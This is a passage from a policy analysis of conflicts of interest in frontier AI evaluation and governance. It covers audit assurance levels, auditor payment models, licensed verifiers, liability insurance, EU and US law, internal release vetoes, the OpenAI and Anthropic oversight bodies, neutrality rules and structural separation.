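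The hope of being bought by a developer could affect an evaluator's judgement long before any offer is made. The founders of a small testing company might earn far more by selling it to a developer than from years of fees, so they would have a reason to stay on good terms with every likely buyer. Apollo's refusal of outside grants and investments from developers wouldn't remove that incentive. It would help to require evaluators to disclose takeover talks, and to bar developers from presenting a newly bought company's recent reports as independent evidence.

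### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, launched a nonprofit called AVERI in January 2026 to promote independent audits of AI developers. The proposal he and his co-authors published that month defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Time and access | Example of what an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
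|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and some internal documents | Tests found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, company records and staff interviews | The company's own test results are reproducible and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
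| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring system; collusion; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, checks on hardware and surprise inspections | The company is keeping to its commitments even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

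Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

Audits at the lower levels can catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch a company that is lying. Readers can also infer too much from them. An auditor might correctly conclude that a developer's public chatbot is safe while the company uses a more capable model, such as Anthropic's Model 2, internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

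They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's eleven-week study in 2026 had some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews, but did not include tests of the unreleased models.

### Safeguards for independence, and the missing payment model

Under the proposal, lead auditors could not own shares in the developer they audit, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose any they own. Staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. Audit firms could not sell consulting to the developers they audit, and standard contracts would make it harder for developers to seek out a lenient auditor.

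Brundage and colleagues also want to limit how much of an auditor's revenue comes from one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. An auditor that earned equal fees from every client would need at least ten clients to meet the first limit and seven to meet the second. Fewer frontier developers than that may be willing to pay for audits, so Brundage and colleagues suggest raising the limit or letting auditors earn money from other work.

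They don't recommend any way of paying auditors, because there is little evidence on the alternatives. The Gujarat experiment is among the best available. They list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and payments from large customers as possibilities, and wanted progress by the end of 2026. But their AAL-3 rules out payment by the audited company, so they evidently consider that arrangement too weak for the highest stakes.

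Some of the proposal's co-authors have conflicts of interest themselves. They include staff of METR and Apollo, which might gain work if audits became standard, and of the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks. That company also helps fund AVERI, according to Fortune (2026). AVERI accepts donations from non-executive employees of frontier developers, but METR does not.

### Five ways to select and pay an assessor

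The main designs differ in who selects the assessor, who pays, who sets the standard and who is liable if the model causes harm.

| Design | Who selects | Who pays | Who sets the standard | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee-pays | Developer | Developer | Developer and assessor, by contract | Developer; assessor for its own negligence |
| Levy with random assignment | Public body, by lot | All developers, through the levy | Public body | Developer; assessor for its own negligence |
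| Licensed private verifiers | Usually the developer, from an approved list | Developer | Government sets the goals; verifiers choose the tests | Developer, perhaps with some legal protection |
| Insurers | Insurer, which the developer has chosen | Developer, through its premium | Insurer, above any legal minimum | Insurer up to the policy limit, then the developer |
| Government testing | Government | Taxpayers, or developers through a fee | Government | Developer |

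Developers could afford a levy to fund audits. If those covered had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.05% levy would raise $50 million a year, enough for ten audits at $5 million each. If auditors were assigned at random, a developer couldn't reward a lenient one with more business. It could still answer questions slowly or withhold documents, so the auditor would also need a legal right of access.

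Government testers can have that legal right, and they may know classified weapons information that private auditors can't see. But they have to compete with AI companies for staff while offering public-sector pay, and a change of government can change their priorities.

### The case against verifiers that developers choose

Several American proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check whether developers meet safety goals. Supporters argue that officials understand the technology less well than developers and that detailed rules would soon become outdated, while competing verifiers could keep improving their tests.

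The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire IVOs to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. California's SB 813, which failed, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. Connecticut has enacted a pilot under which the state may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

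The main objection in AI Frontiers' essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* is that developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers. A strict verifier could lose clients to a more lenient one.

Licensing doesn't solve this problem, even if every verifier is honest and competent. Suppose five verifiers would give the same company different safety scores, with a standard deviation of 5 points out of 100. If the developer hired the one it knew to be the most lenient, its score would be about 5.8 points higher on average than if it chose at random. Testing several model variants and publishing only the best score inflates results in the same way. US regulators recognised Moody's and S&P before the 2008 crisis, but both agencies still gave in to pressure from clients.

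An opinion article in Fortune (2026) defends the FRONTIER Act by pointing out that Boeing, drug companies and public companies don't get the final say on their own work. The comparison is a good argument for outside checks but a weaker argument for letting developers choose their own evaluators, since public companies pay their auditors and Boeing employs many of the people who approve its designs.

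*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, criticises OpenAI for proposing that developers hire their own auditors without a government licensing system. OpenAI would have the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation decide how auditors measure safety, while Anthropic and an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have it decide what counts as safe enough. Fathom prefers the second approach, with good reason, because a verifier that sets its own pass mark can please a client by lowering it, even if all verifiers use the same test.

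A licensing authority could reduce the pressure on verifiers by repeating some of their audits and withdrawing the licences of verifiers that missed serious problems. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body, modelled on the board that inspects the auditors of American public companies. Its inspectors would need the same access to developers as the original auditors had.

### What insurers could add

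As an alternative, the Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. Unlike a verifier that depends on fees, an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to assess the developer accurately. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests charging developers less if they meet safety standards or earn certification, much as car insurers charge careful drivers less. The Institute for Law & AI adds that insurers can monitor customers after selling a policy and pay for safety research that reduces future claims.

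In the earlier release example, a release earns 100 and might cause harm of 10,000, so society would want the chance of harm to be below 1%. A company worth only 1,000 would go ahead at any chance below 10%, even if it estimated the risk correctly. Suppose the law makes the company buy insurance covering 3,000 of harm, at a price equal to the expected payout. At a probability of harm p, the company's expected cost rises from 1,000p to 4,000p, so it releases the model only if p is below 2.5%. In this example, insurance prevents bad releases with a risk between 2.5% and 10%, but still allows those with a risk between 1% and 2.5%.

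The benefit depends on how well the insurer can measure p. If the insurer charged every developer the same premium, a safer model would save its developer nothing on insurance. The developer would also have less reason to prevent smaller harms, a problem economists call moral hazard. Without insurance, it would have to pay for a harm of 500 itself, but with a flat premium the insurer would pay and the developer's costs wouldn't change.

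Insurers currently struggle to measure AI risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they can't see which models their customers use, for what purposes, or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers couldn't reliably verify customers' security. An AI insurer would need auditors too, but it would have a reason to hire strict ones.

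Extreme losses are harder to insure, even when everyone agrees on the odds. Suppose a $10 billion loss has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $10 million a year, but the insurer needs to have $10 billion available. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital costs $500 million a year, 50 times the expected loss. Insurers normally reduce this cost by using the same capital to back many unrelated risks, such as storms in Florida and earthquakes in Japan. That works less well when thousands of customers use the same AI model, because it could fail for all of them at once.

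The loss could also be shared through catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes. Buyers of these bonds earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests making developers share liability for each other's catastrophes, so that they would have a reason to monitor one another and might set up a joint insurance fund. Competitors would understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer, but they might also use the arrangement to learn each other's secrets or keep new companies out.

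Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover disasters and charge developers according to their risk. Developers of large models would have to participate. A government can bear much larger losses than an insurer, but Trout acknowledges that even governments can't pay for a disaster that threatens humanity's existence. Charging a fee in advance could still discourage developers from taking such a risk, but someone would have to estimate the risk without past claims to learn from.

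Brundage and colleagues think insurance is best suited to ordinary failures when businesses use AI, such as a model deleting a client's records. Insurers would have claims to learn from, and the losses would usually be small enough for them to pay. For catastrophic risk, an insurer's estimate would rest on the same kind of judgement as a developer's risk report, and the insurer wouldn't have to publish its estimate.

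Some of the research in favour of insurance also comes from people with an interest in the business. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) was written by someone who works at the AI Underwriting Company, though the paper states that the company did not fund it.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the European Union, California and New York do not require developers to get an independent body's approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model.

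The EU comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Developers of the most capable models can show they comply with its AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. The code commits them to independent external evaluations, including after release, unless they can't find a qualified evaluator or the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. According to Brundage and colleagues, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed as of January. The developer generally chooses the evaluator, but the Act also lets the European Commission evaluate models itself or appoint experts to do so.

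The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. For most of the uses it lists, the supplier checks its own system. Some biometric systems need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated, unless the supplier has followed official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products, which often involve a notified body. Suppliers usually choose and pay these bodies, so this route also has the auditee-pays problem. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

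California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers their approach to using outside assessors, and to disclose how far such assessors were involved in each new frontier model. It doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article by a member of Fathom, calls such laws progress but objects that developers still evaluate themselves. Fathom wants Congress to require independent verification organizations (IVOs), but its description of this gap is accurate.

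### Staff, secrecy, delay and box-ticking

If every frontier developer had to be audited tomorrow, there would be too few people to do it thoroughly. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. Suppose a thorough audit takes ten people six months, and ten developers each need two a year. That is 100 person-years of work annually, a third of the capacity of 300 specialists, who already have other work. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement describing METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced". Barnes adds that fast-rising pay at AI companies makes it harder to recruit.

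Strict rules against conflicts of interest would worsen the shortage of qualified evaluators, because many of the best-qualified have worked for developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor without such ties. They also suggest training academic researchers.

Every outsider with access to a model's secrets could leak them or have them stolen. To reduce this risk, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by code names, which only the researchers working on them know. It still had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in one and probed its public-facing systems in the other, but METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Auditors can also work on a developer's premises or on computers it has secured,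 but then they have to stop the developer from watching the tests and training its next model to pass them.

Audits can delay useful products, or finish too late to matter. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after Fable 5.1, so a three-month audit of the older model would have ended after its replacement went on sale. Brundage and colleagues propose checking once or twice a year on things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a shorter review, and software would continuously monitor for smaller changes.

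If developers know exactly what auditors will check, they may prepare for the checklist and neglect risks that aren't on it. Giving auditors more freedom makes preparation harder, but also makes it easier for a lenient auditor to justify a favourable conclusion. Professional discipline could help. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, recommends public registers of qualified assessors, regular tests of their competence and published results of disciplinary cases.

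Holding auditors liable for their mistakes would also encourage them to be careful, but an audit firm that earns $1 million from a job can't cover billions in damages. If fully liable, it might refuse to audit the most dangerous models. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors who work in good faith and follow professional standards, as long as the developer or the auditor remains liable for any harm. They warn that letting developers escape liability in return for a shallow audit would be worse than leaving the law as it is.

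## Separating functions within companies and splitting companies apart

An outside auditor checks a judgement after a developer has made it. Another approach is to change who makes the judgement. The mildest version changes how a company's teams pay for software, and the most drastic forbids one company from owning two related businesses.

Comparing two kinds of company helps show which conflicts of interest each option can address. A cloud owner, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, rents out servers, trains models and sells a coding tool. A stand-alone laboratory, such as Anthropic, trains models and sells a coding tool but depends on other companies for most of its servers.

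### Letting teams choose and pay for their own tools

A company can give each engineering team a budget and let it buy whichever tool it likes. The team doesn't have sales targets for the company's product, so it has little reason to care whether a rival loses revenue. The team's choice then depends on what the company charges it for the in-house tool.

In the earlier tool-choice example, the company's own tool was worth $500 a month per engineer, while the rival's was worth $600 and cost $150. If the team gets the in-house tool free, that tool is $50 ahead and the team keeps it. If the team has to pay the $60 running cost, the rival's tool is $10 ahead. With an internal price of t, the team switches when

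v_r − v_o > p_r − t.

Switching is efficient when the rival's tool is better by more than c_r − c_o + L, so the internal price that leads to an efficient choice is

t = (p_r − c_r) + c_o − L.

In the example this is $140, which is the rival's $90 margin plus the $60 running cost, minus $10 for useful feedback. An arm's-length price, the price an unrelated customer would pay, comes close. If outsiders pay $150 for the company's tool, the company could charge its own teams the same and give them a $10 credit for reporting faults.

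The company has little financial reason to do this, because it came out $20 a month ahead for each engineer who used its own tool. It has more reason when computing power is scarce, because a low internal price then hides the cost of turning customers away. Managers can also defeat the reform by discounting the in-house tool or by refusing to approve the rival's, as Amazon did with Codex.

### Blind trials with the criteria fixed first

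A team with its own budget may still overrate a tool that colleagues built. A trial can correct this if the people who judge the work don't know which tool produced it. Engineers can usually recognise the tool they are using, but reviewers of the finished code often can't. A company can also run its own model and a rival's inside the same tool, which hides the model's identity from the engineers as well.

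Before anyone sees the results, the company should write down what would make it switch tools. Suppose it compares two equally good tools on speed, quality and cost, and chance affects each measure independently. Its own tool will come out ahead on at least one measure seven times in eight, which lets a manager who picks the deciding measure afterwards justify keeping it. The company could instead commit to switching if the rival's task completion rate is ten percentage points higher at a similar cost. If each tool completes about half its tasks, a trial with 400 tasks per tool has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large.

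Published scores need a similar separation. The staff who choose the tests and the rival models for comparison could publish their results without approval from marketing. This would make it harder to leave out bad results, though the evaluators would still work for the company whose model they were scoring.

### A safety team that can block a release

AI developers often pay their staff partly in shares, so a safety chief can have a stake in a launch even if her bonus doesn't depend on sales. If she holds $10 million of shares and blocking the launch would cut the company's value by 2%, she loses $200,000 by blocking it. The company could instead pay her in cash or in a fund that holds many companies' shares. That might make the job harder to fill, and it wouldn't remove her loyalty to colleagues. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, even agents on a fixed fee were biased towards their own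 side.

A safety chief needs a manager who has no stake in the product's launch. Boeing's managers controlled the pay and promotion of the employees who approved its aircraft. The safety chief could instead report to a committee of directors. The settlement between American regulators and investment banks suggests that such a separation works better when someone outside the company enforces it.

These changes can make the estimate of danger more accurate, but the company may still act on it badly. In the earlier release example, a company that bears only 30% of the harm releases a model whenever the chance of disaster is below 3.3%, although society would want a limit of 1%. A safety chief who can block releases, and whose job is to count all the harm, would apply the 1% limit, but it may go back to 3.3% if the chief executive can overrule her. The safety chief could also be too cautious,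 since people would blame her for a disaster but might never notice the benefits of a release she blocked.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes requiring anyone who overrides a pause to record their name and reasons before the release. Sharma also proposes that, before the company approves a launch, its finance chief model a 90-day delay to find out whether the company could afford to use its own safeguard.

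Anthropic could probably afford a delay. It had $131 billion on hand and third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Losing a fifth of a quarter's revenue to a delay would cost it about $3.4 billion, less than 3% of the money it had on hand. But Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, so it needs to keep growing quickly, and even a delay it could easily afford might alarm investors.

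### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial company, has a Safety and Security Committee with formal power to block releases. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that, under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, an internal advisory group assesses the risks, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated substitute decides whether to release the model.

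The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, who became a foundation director in September 2026, also sits only on that board, though he attends meetings of the company's board without a vote. Nearly all the other foundation directors are also directors of the company. Serving on both boards gives them better information, but it also gives them duties to the business whose launches the committee may need to stop.

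The foundation also has a financial interest. It owns 26% of OpenAI, so each $1 billion added to the company's value makes the foundation $260 million richer. The directors can't keep that money, but they may want it for the foundation's charitable work. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

There is no public record of the committee blocking a release. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its safety chief cited company standards, not an order from the committee. The committee may have influenced the decision privately, or it may not have needed to act because the internal process worked well enough.

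OpenAI's nonprofit board did use a much larger power in November 2023, when it fired Altman. Nearly all of the company's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety, so it didn't test whether the board could stop a dangerous model. But it showed that staff and investors can defeat a board that has legal authority to act. Delaying one model for two months might provoke less resistance than dismissing the chief executive, which would make the committee's narrower power easier to use.

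### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust mainly chooses directors, and it can elect and remove four of the company's seven. It has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust's special share carries no right to profits, so unlike OpenAI's foundation, the trust itself gains nothing when the company's value rises.

Anthropic's seven founders have jointly controlled 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, since the company went public on 19 November 2026. These terms are set out in its filing for investors, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and regards it as a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

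The trust's majority on the board is also weaker than it looks. Sharma notes that one of the trust's four seats needs additional approval. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that one of the four was empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. If the two groups had disagreed, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have had the deciding vote.

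In October the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that the fifth seat had been vacant since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who hopes for a well-paid job at the company has a reason to avoid quarrels with its managers, even without owning shares, though nothing suggests that the prospect of the job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee. Requiring former trustees to wait several years before joining Anthropic would remove much of that incentive.

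Accounts differ on whether the trust can stop a release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, while Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that under the filing the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic's scaling policy helps reconcile the two accounts. The chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate, but the board and the trust must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the risk unavoidable.

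This veto covers the excuse that rivals will build the same thing, which is tempting because any developer in a race can use it. But managers write the first version of the argument, and they don't need the trust's approval if they conclude that a model's risk is low in absolute terms, so they have a reason to reach that conclusion.

The trust's public record consists mostly of appointments, such as that of the drug company executive Vas Narasimhan to the board in April 2026. The trust could have asked for an outside review of Anthropic's August risk report but had not. Outsiders would also struggle to make the trust act. Sharma explains that shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year. If those shares were worth $1 trillion, a group would need to hold $100 billion worth.

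Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, legal scholars at Harvard, think investors should be able to remove such guardians. They cite the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors announced in 2021 that they would not renew the agreement with its Israeli licensee. The owner, Unilever, lost billions in market value and then gave the licensee permanent rights, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. According to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, they argue that guardians who know they can lose their jobs will push the company only as far as investors will tolerate.

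That may be good advice for keeping a company stable, but it has a weakness as a remedy for a conflict of interest, because investors will be least tolerant when a safety decision is most expensive. A better compromise might be to let shareholders replace the guardians only after a delay of a year or two, so that they couldn't reverse a particular decision by removing the people who made it.

### Neutrality rules for model suppliers

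Internal reforms do little for companies that buy a developer's models and compete with its products. Neutrality rules would let the developer compete with these customers but require it to treat them fairly. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, takes the idea from net neutrality, which requires internet providers to carry different companies' traffic on equal terms.

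The proposed rule would prohibit a developer from discriminating unreasonably between similar users, including its own products, in access, price, speed or quality of service. The developer could still charge more for faster service and refuse customers who broke the law or posed security risks. The rule would have barred Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf on the grounds that OpenAI was about to buy it.

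Developers can also have reasons to favour companies they don't own. OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, so OpenAI benefits if Harvey beats other legal products that run on its models. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission finding of similar favouritism in the supply of chips, where a large cloud company gave a start-up lower priority so that it could serve a model developer it had partnered with.

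A regulator would notice if a supplier cut off a customer, but slightly slower service would be harder to spot. To detect it, the regulator could send identical requests through different customers' accounts and time the replies. If replies average ten seconds with a standard deviation of six, a cheap test of about 2,300 requests from each account would have an 80% chance of detecting a half-second delay.

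Deciding which customers are similar would be harder. Anthropic could argue that a coding company owned by OpenAI is different from an independent one, because its owner might use Claude's output to train a competing model. That danger is real, but if it always justified refusal, the rule would do little to protect the customers most likely to need it.

Some investors doubt that a rule is needed, because a supplier that abuses its position may soon lose it to a better model. OpenAI's share of business spending on models fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% two years later. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that even a temporary leader can do lasting damage, and Windsurf did lose some users soon after it lost direct access to Claude. Ramzanali and Rajan favour a law passed by Congress over action by regulators, lawsuits or voluntary promises. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) repeat the case for a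 ban in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. A government could impose neutrality more quickly by making it a condition of its own contracts.

The proposal deals with foreclosure and with self-preferencing in what a developer sells. It would not affect which tools the developer's engineers use, how it scores its models or whether it releases them.

### Banning companies from owning adjacent businesses

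A supplier that obeys a neutrality rule still earns more when its own product beats a customer's, so it has a reason to look for loopholes. In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, argued for removing that motive. She was writing about companies such as Amazon and Google, which compete with businesses that need their platforms.

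The two main dangers Khan identified are that a platform can favour its own products and that it can use its customers' sales data to copy their best ideas. Businesses that expect either may invest less from the start. Rules against such conduct require a regulator to keep watching a company that knows far more about its own operations than the regulator does. A ban on owning both a platform and a business that competes on it is easier to check, because the regulator needs to know only who owns what.

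American law has often taken this approach. A 1906 law stopped railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because a railway that owned coal mines could overcharge other mines or refuse them wagons. Other laws kept banks out of most commercial businesses. Khan's argument is strongest when customers have no good alternative to the platform, as with the railways. Leading AI models have several competitors, so the parallel is weaker, although cloud computing is more concentrated.

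Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman apply similar reasoning to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the industry into layers, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications, and describe how a powerful company at one layer can exploit those that depend on it. Their remedies include keeping such a company out of neighbouring layers, or letting it operate there only if it treats everyone alike. They also recommend a public AI option, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Helps to Chart the Future of AI Governance in Washington*.

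*After the AI Crash* (2026), a more recent white paper, suggests a "Glass-Steagall for AI" as one of the reforms Congress should consider if AI investment collapses. The name refers to a 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the paper.

A ban would have to cover investments as well as ownership of whole businesses. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all put billions of dollars into Anthropic. Its strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares, which don't let them elect directors. But the shares gain value when Claude does well, which gives a cloud company that owns them a reason to favour Claude over other models on its servers.

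### What happened after two earlier separations

Until 1984, AT&T ran most local telephone lines in the United States, along with the dominant long-distance service and a large equipment business. Its long-distance competitors needed its local lines, much as companies that make AI applications need models. To settle an antitrust case, AT&T gave up its local companies, which became seven independent regional firms.

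In *The Breakup of the Bell System and Its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that telecommunications patents by American inventors rose by 19% after the split. Companies unconnected to AT&T accounted for the increase, which fits Khan's claim that dependent businesses invest more when a gatekeeper stops competing with them. But patents are only a rough measure of useful innovation, and AT&T's monopoly over local lines had been unusually complete.

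The results in electricity are more mixed. From the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and local utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent companies. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the reactors' operating performance improved by about 10%, mostly because they spent less time shut down. They valued the extra electricity at roughly $2.5 billion a year. But the sales also brought many reactors under the same owners, who could keep more of the profit from running them well, so separation explains only part of the improvement.

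Separation can also give a power company a stronger motive to raise prices. Suppose a company generates 100 units of electricity and has promised 80 of them to its own households at a fixed price. If it pushes the wholesale price up by $10 a unit, it gains $200 on the other 20 units. If it had no households to supply, it would gain $1,000 on all 100.

James Bushnell, Erin Mansur and Celeste Saravia (2008), in *Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition*, simulated this effect in several American markets. They estimated that preventing generators from owning retailers or signing long-term contracts with them, as California had largely done, would have led to far higher prices and raised production costs by over 45%. Their figure depends on a model of how companies compete, but it is a reason not to separate businesses and restrict contracts between them at the same time. After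 a split, AI companies would need to remain free to sign long contracts for computing power.

### The case against splitting AI companies

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor, defends the partnerships between cloud companies and AI laboratories in *The Case Against Preemptive Antitrust in the Generative Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (2024). A new laboratory needs a lot of money and computing power before it has many customers. A cloud company can provide both and sell the laboratory's models to businesses that already use its servers. In his view, the partnerships help new companies challenge established ones.

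Anthropic's history supports his argument. With money and servers from Amazon and Google, it overtook OpenAI in sales to businesses, even though both investors make competing models. A strict ban on such investments in 2023 might have protected smaller developers from favouritism but left OpenAI with one fewer serious competitor. The argument is weaker now that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and can sell shares to the public. New laboratories may still need a rich partner, so a ban only on investments in the largest developers would do less damage than a general one.

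A split could also bring back double markups, though contracts can prevent some of them. A cloud company's engineers might stop sending useful fault reports once they no longer had to use their former sister company's coding tool. In the tool-choice example, these reports were worth $10 a month per engineer, and the tool's new owner could pay for them.

Enforcing the boundary between models and applications could be harder. OpenAI trains its models to summarise old material during long tasks and uses the same feature in Codex. If the law separated models from applications, someone would have to decide which company could build this feature, and the answer might change with the next model. The AT&T settlement created similar problems by barring the regional companies from several lines of business, so they had to ask a federal court for exceptions until Congress replaced the arrangement in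 1996. This kind of supervision would have even more trouble keeping up with products that change every few months.

Separating cloud computing from model development would be easier to enforce, since renting out servers is clearly a different business from training a model. But it would not remove the many conflicts of interest in AI evaluation that arise entirely within one of those businesses.

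### Testing the options on a cloud owner and a laboratory

| Option | Effect on the cloud owner | Effect on the stand-alone laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Team budgets with arm's-length prices | Removes the in-house tool's price advantage | The same, where rivals' terms allow its staff to use their tools |
| Blind trials with fixed criteria | Correct overrating of the in-house tool | The same |
| Independent safety chief with power to block | Makes risk estimates more accurate; stops bad releases unless overruled | The same |
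| Neutrality rule for models | Protects customers that compete with its applications | The same |
| Ban on owning both cloud and models | Frees staff who stay with the cloud business to choose any tool | Almost none, though cloud companies may have to sell their shares in it |
| Ban on owning both models and coding tools | Removes the motive to mistreat independent coding tools | The same, but it still uses and grades its own model |
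| Outside control of evaluation or release | Takes the final judgement away from the seller | The same |

Splitting up the cloud owner would change which tool most of its engineers use. The cloud business would pay the market price for either tool. If both cost $150, the former in-house tool would bring the company $350 a month per engineer and the rival's $450, so it would switch. But the new model company would still pay only $60 to run its own tool and would keep it, as in the original example. If 50,000 engineers stayed with the cloud business and 3,000 left with the models, the split would remove the bias for 94% of the engineers.

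The same law would leave a stand-alone laboratory almost unchanged. It owns no cloud business to sell, and its staff would still write code with its own model, publish scores for that model and judge whether it was safe. Making the laboratory sell off its coding tool wouldn't help much, because its engineers could buy a tool from an independent company and run their own model inside it.

Forbidding a laboratory to use its own model would be counterproductive, because the laboratory would lose feedback on the model and might have to show its code to a competitor. Team budgets and blind trials are better suited to handling the conflict of interest in choosing tools. For published scores and safety judgements, someone outside the company would have to control the evaluation or the release decision. The laboratory could still run its own tests and submit the results.

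Outside control of releases could delay customers' access to new models. If an outside body took six weeks to approve each version, and versions came ten weeks apart, as Fable 5.1 and 5.2 did, customers would spend more than half of that interval waiting for a finished model. Limiting the requirement to models with substantially greater abilities would reduce the delay, but someone other than the developer would have to decide which models qualified.
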